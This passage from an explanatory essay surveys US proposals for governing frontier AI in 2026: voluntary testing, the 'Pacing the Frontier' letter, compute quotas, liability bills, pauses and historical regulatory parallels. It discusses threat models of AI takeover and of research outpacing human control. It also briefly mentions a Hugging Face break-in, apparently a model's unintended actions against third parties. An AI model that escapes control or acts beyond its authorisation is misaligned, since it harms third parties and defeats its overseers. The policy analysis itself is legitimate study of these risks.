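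Some critics want broader oversight. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), from a research group that studies technology's social effects, objects to relying on a single check in a laboratory and calls for oversight at every stage from development to use.

### When would a company leave a voluntary scheme?

Suppose two companies have equally good models ready. If both wait a month for tests, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses a month of sales to its rival. Each company therefore earns more by releasing at once, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. This problem is known as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI laboratories.

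The Lexington Institute's *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* warned that some developers would eventually evade the voluntary framework and that a later order could revoke it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could place them in every company.

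The record so far makes it hard to tell how far companies will cooperate voluntarily. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code, and xAI signed only one chapter, so some companies do reject terms they dislike. The leading American developers have cooperated with Washington, but under the threat of export controls, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do without that threat.

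### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later.

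The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

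Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division. The signers were a small share of the workforce, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noted the absence of xAI.

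Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wanted to start with more openness about training runs and internal deployment, but thought this would not solve an international race. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down. Companies may therefore need the government's help to do so, even if they all want to.

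Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but thought it was "softpedaling". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and Soares doubts that security measures could contain it. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought it would have lost the letter many signatures.

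The letter does not name any particular rule. It makes a strong case for preparing to slow AI down, which someone who favours only notice and preview could also accept.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed specific rules, including one that would let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. Customers would then probably get each new model before the company used it to build the next one.

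Lorica doubts that a law could define the work it would restrict. A coding agent might improve a small part of a training system, or run experiments and choose the best result. A rule that covered both would affect much of a laboratory's daily work.

Another proposal would restrict how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish that research's results and most of its code. Auditors would not have to separate safety research from work on new abilities, because a company gains little from discoveries it has to share with rivals.

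That leaves 5% for everything else. A company with a million H100 chips would have 50,000 left, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40% of full speed. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than that. The rule would therefore still allow some frontier training runs. It would slow progress mainly by leaving few chips for experiments.

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below a set level. The group's example is 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 17 months, the total would be:

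1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40, or about 40%

The group calls its own 1% risk limit "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group proposes 1% because it assumes, for illustration, that racing ahead would carry a 75% risk. Nobody can check such numbers against past cases. The group also admits that a hostile government could abuse risk assessments more easily than a computing quota that applies equally to every company.

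The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this authority to ban fully automated AI research.

### Liability for harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes without requiring victims to prove carelessness. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. Customers and cloud companies would be exempt.

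The bill deals well with efficient training because once a developer has carried out one training run above 10^26 operations, it is liable for any sufficiently dangerous general-purpose model it controls, including smaller ones.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to judge each model. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $20 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, victims could recover at most 4% of their losses, so the company would not bear most of the risk it took. Insurance could help, but Lorica points out that insurers have little past data for setting prices.

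The model bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which fell well short of a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules might have, because they cover a model's unintended actions against third parties.

### Halting the largest training runs

The Future of Life Institute also organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

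Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that engineers would close a bridge at once if they disagreed this way about its chance of collapse. The comparison makes the AI estimates look firmer than they are, because engineers have records of earlier bridges and AI forecasters have no equivalent. But even a 2% risk is far higher than regulators accept elsewhere. Opponents of a halt must therefore argue that the true risk is much lower, or that a halt would not reduce it.

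A badly designed halt might not work. The AI Futures Project warns that chips would pile up during an international slowdown, and that companies could use them to make very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. A halt in one country would also let others catch up.

### Do weak laws lead to strong ones or replace them?

Passing a modest law could leave Congress unwilling to do more. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the original bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the private assessors it relied on would take years to establish. The June draft that preceded it would have barred states from requiring tests before release, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tougher bills can also override state laws. A Senate draft in September combined such an override with a power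 to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Some people who want much stronger rules still support modest ones. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill a "great first step" because it would train officials to assess AI and set a precedent for imposing costs on developers. The paper also expresses regret that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Belfield describes how notice could grow into a required risk assessment, and then into required approval for each large run, as with rocket launches.

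American drug law developed roughly this way. The 1906 law dealt mainly with false labels. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and officials could seize it only because its maker had wrongly called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale, but a company could normally start selling after 60 days unless officials objected.

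Under that law, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. In 1962 Congress replaced automatic clearance with formal approval. The weaker law had given the agency the staff and experience it needed to enforce a stronger one, but reaching formal approval took 56 years and two disasters.

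Dietary supplements show how a notice rule can last. Since 1994, American companies have had to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 75 days before selling many new ingredients, but they don't need its approval. The FDA must prove that a supplement is unsafe to take it off the market. It did not ban ephedra, a stimulant linked to deaths, until 2004.

Finance offers a closer parallel to pre-emption. A 2000 federal law exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. Congress imposed broad reporting and clearing rules only in 2010, after the financial crisis.

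Aviation and nuclear power are poor evidence that light oversight can be tightened gradually, because the United States began with strict controls on both. It has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since the 1920s, and it kept nuclear technology under a government monopoly until 1954. International nuclear inspections did grow stronger, but largely because inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

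In these cases, weak laws seem to have led to stronger ones mainly when they built a capable agency and left room for other rules, and how strict they were seems to have mattered less. An important difference with AI is that officials cannot recall an open-weight model, whereas they could pull a bad drug from shops while Congress debated.

Recent American bills have moved closer to what the critics want. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-emption before Trahan agreed. By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws.

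### Open-weight and foreign models

The White House's August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, but stricter American rules could cover American developers that publish their weights. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, would make these developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. Many developers might then stop publishing powerful models. Anthropic, which worries about misuse of such models, said in July that it had never advocated banning them, according to Willison.

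U.S. law is harder to enforce against a foreign developer. Congress can ban a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it cannot stop the company from training one in China or putting the weights online. An American court could order the company to pay damages but might be unable to collect them.

Belfield's answer is to bar countries without an approved system of AI oversight from importing the most advanced chips. Many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Import controls would work less well as training becomes more efficient, and they would do nothing about model weights already online.

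The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two broad strategies, slowing Chinese development and negotiating with Beijing. Amodei's September essay included both, calling for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, along with an agreement to test models before release and limit how fast AI improves itself.

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. It estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That gives the United States some time to strengthen its security, but a longer halt would need China's cooperation.

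### The case for starting with modest rules

Defenders of modest rules say such rules can pass. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency laws, while no American government has enacted a licensing law for frontier models. Even the modest bills have stalled in Congress, but they need to win over fewer lawmakers. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and would probably face a presidential veto.

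Modest rules also do little harm if the danger turns out to be overstated. Even Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, supports security requirements for training. Giving notice of a training run takes a company some staff time, while a quota that left 5% of its computing power for new models could wreck its research with no benefit to safety.

The essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, on the forum LessWrong, argues from the perspective of people worried about AI that notice and preview are not enough. Its author read all 269 pages of the June draft and found "many beneficial first steps".

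Modest rules can also produce evidence for or against stricter ones. Ball (2025) drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would have combined transparency with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. By July 2026 Ball had joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier". Ball was still unsure whether a slowdown would be necessary, but said it would be negligent not to plan for one.

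Three years may be too long to wait. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can fully automate software engineering, so evidence meant to help prepare for that change could arrive after it. Strict laws are also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, developers would not have to follow most of its rules until January 2029. Only the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.
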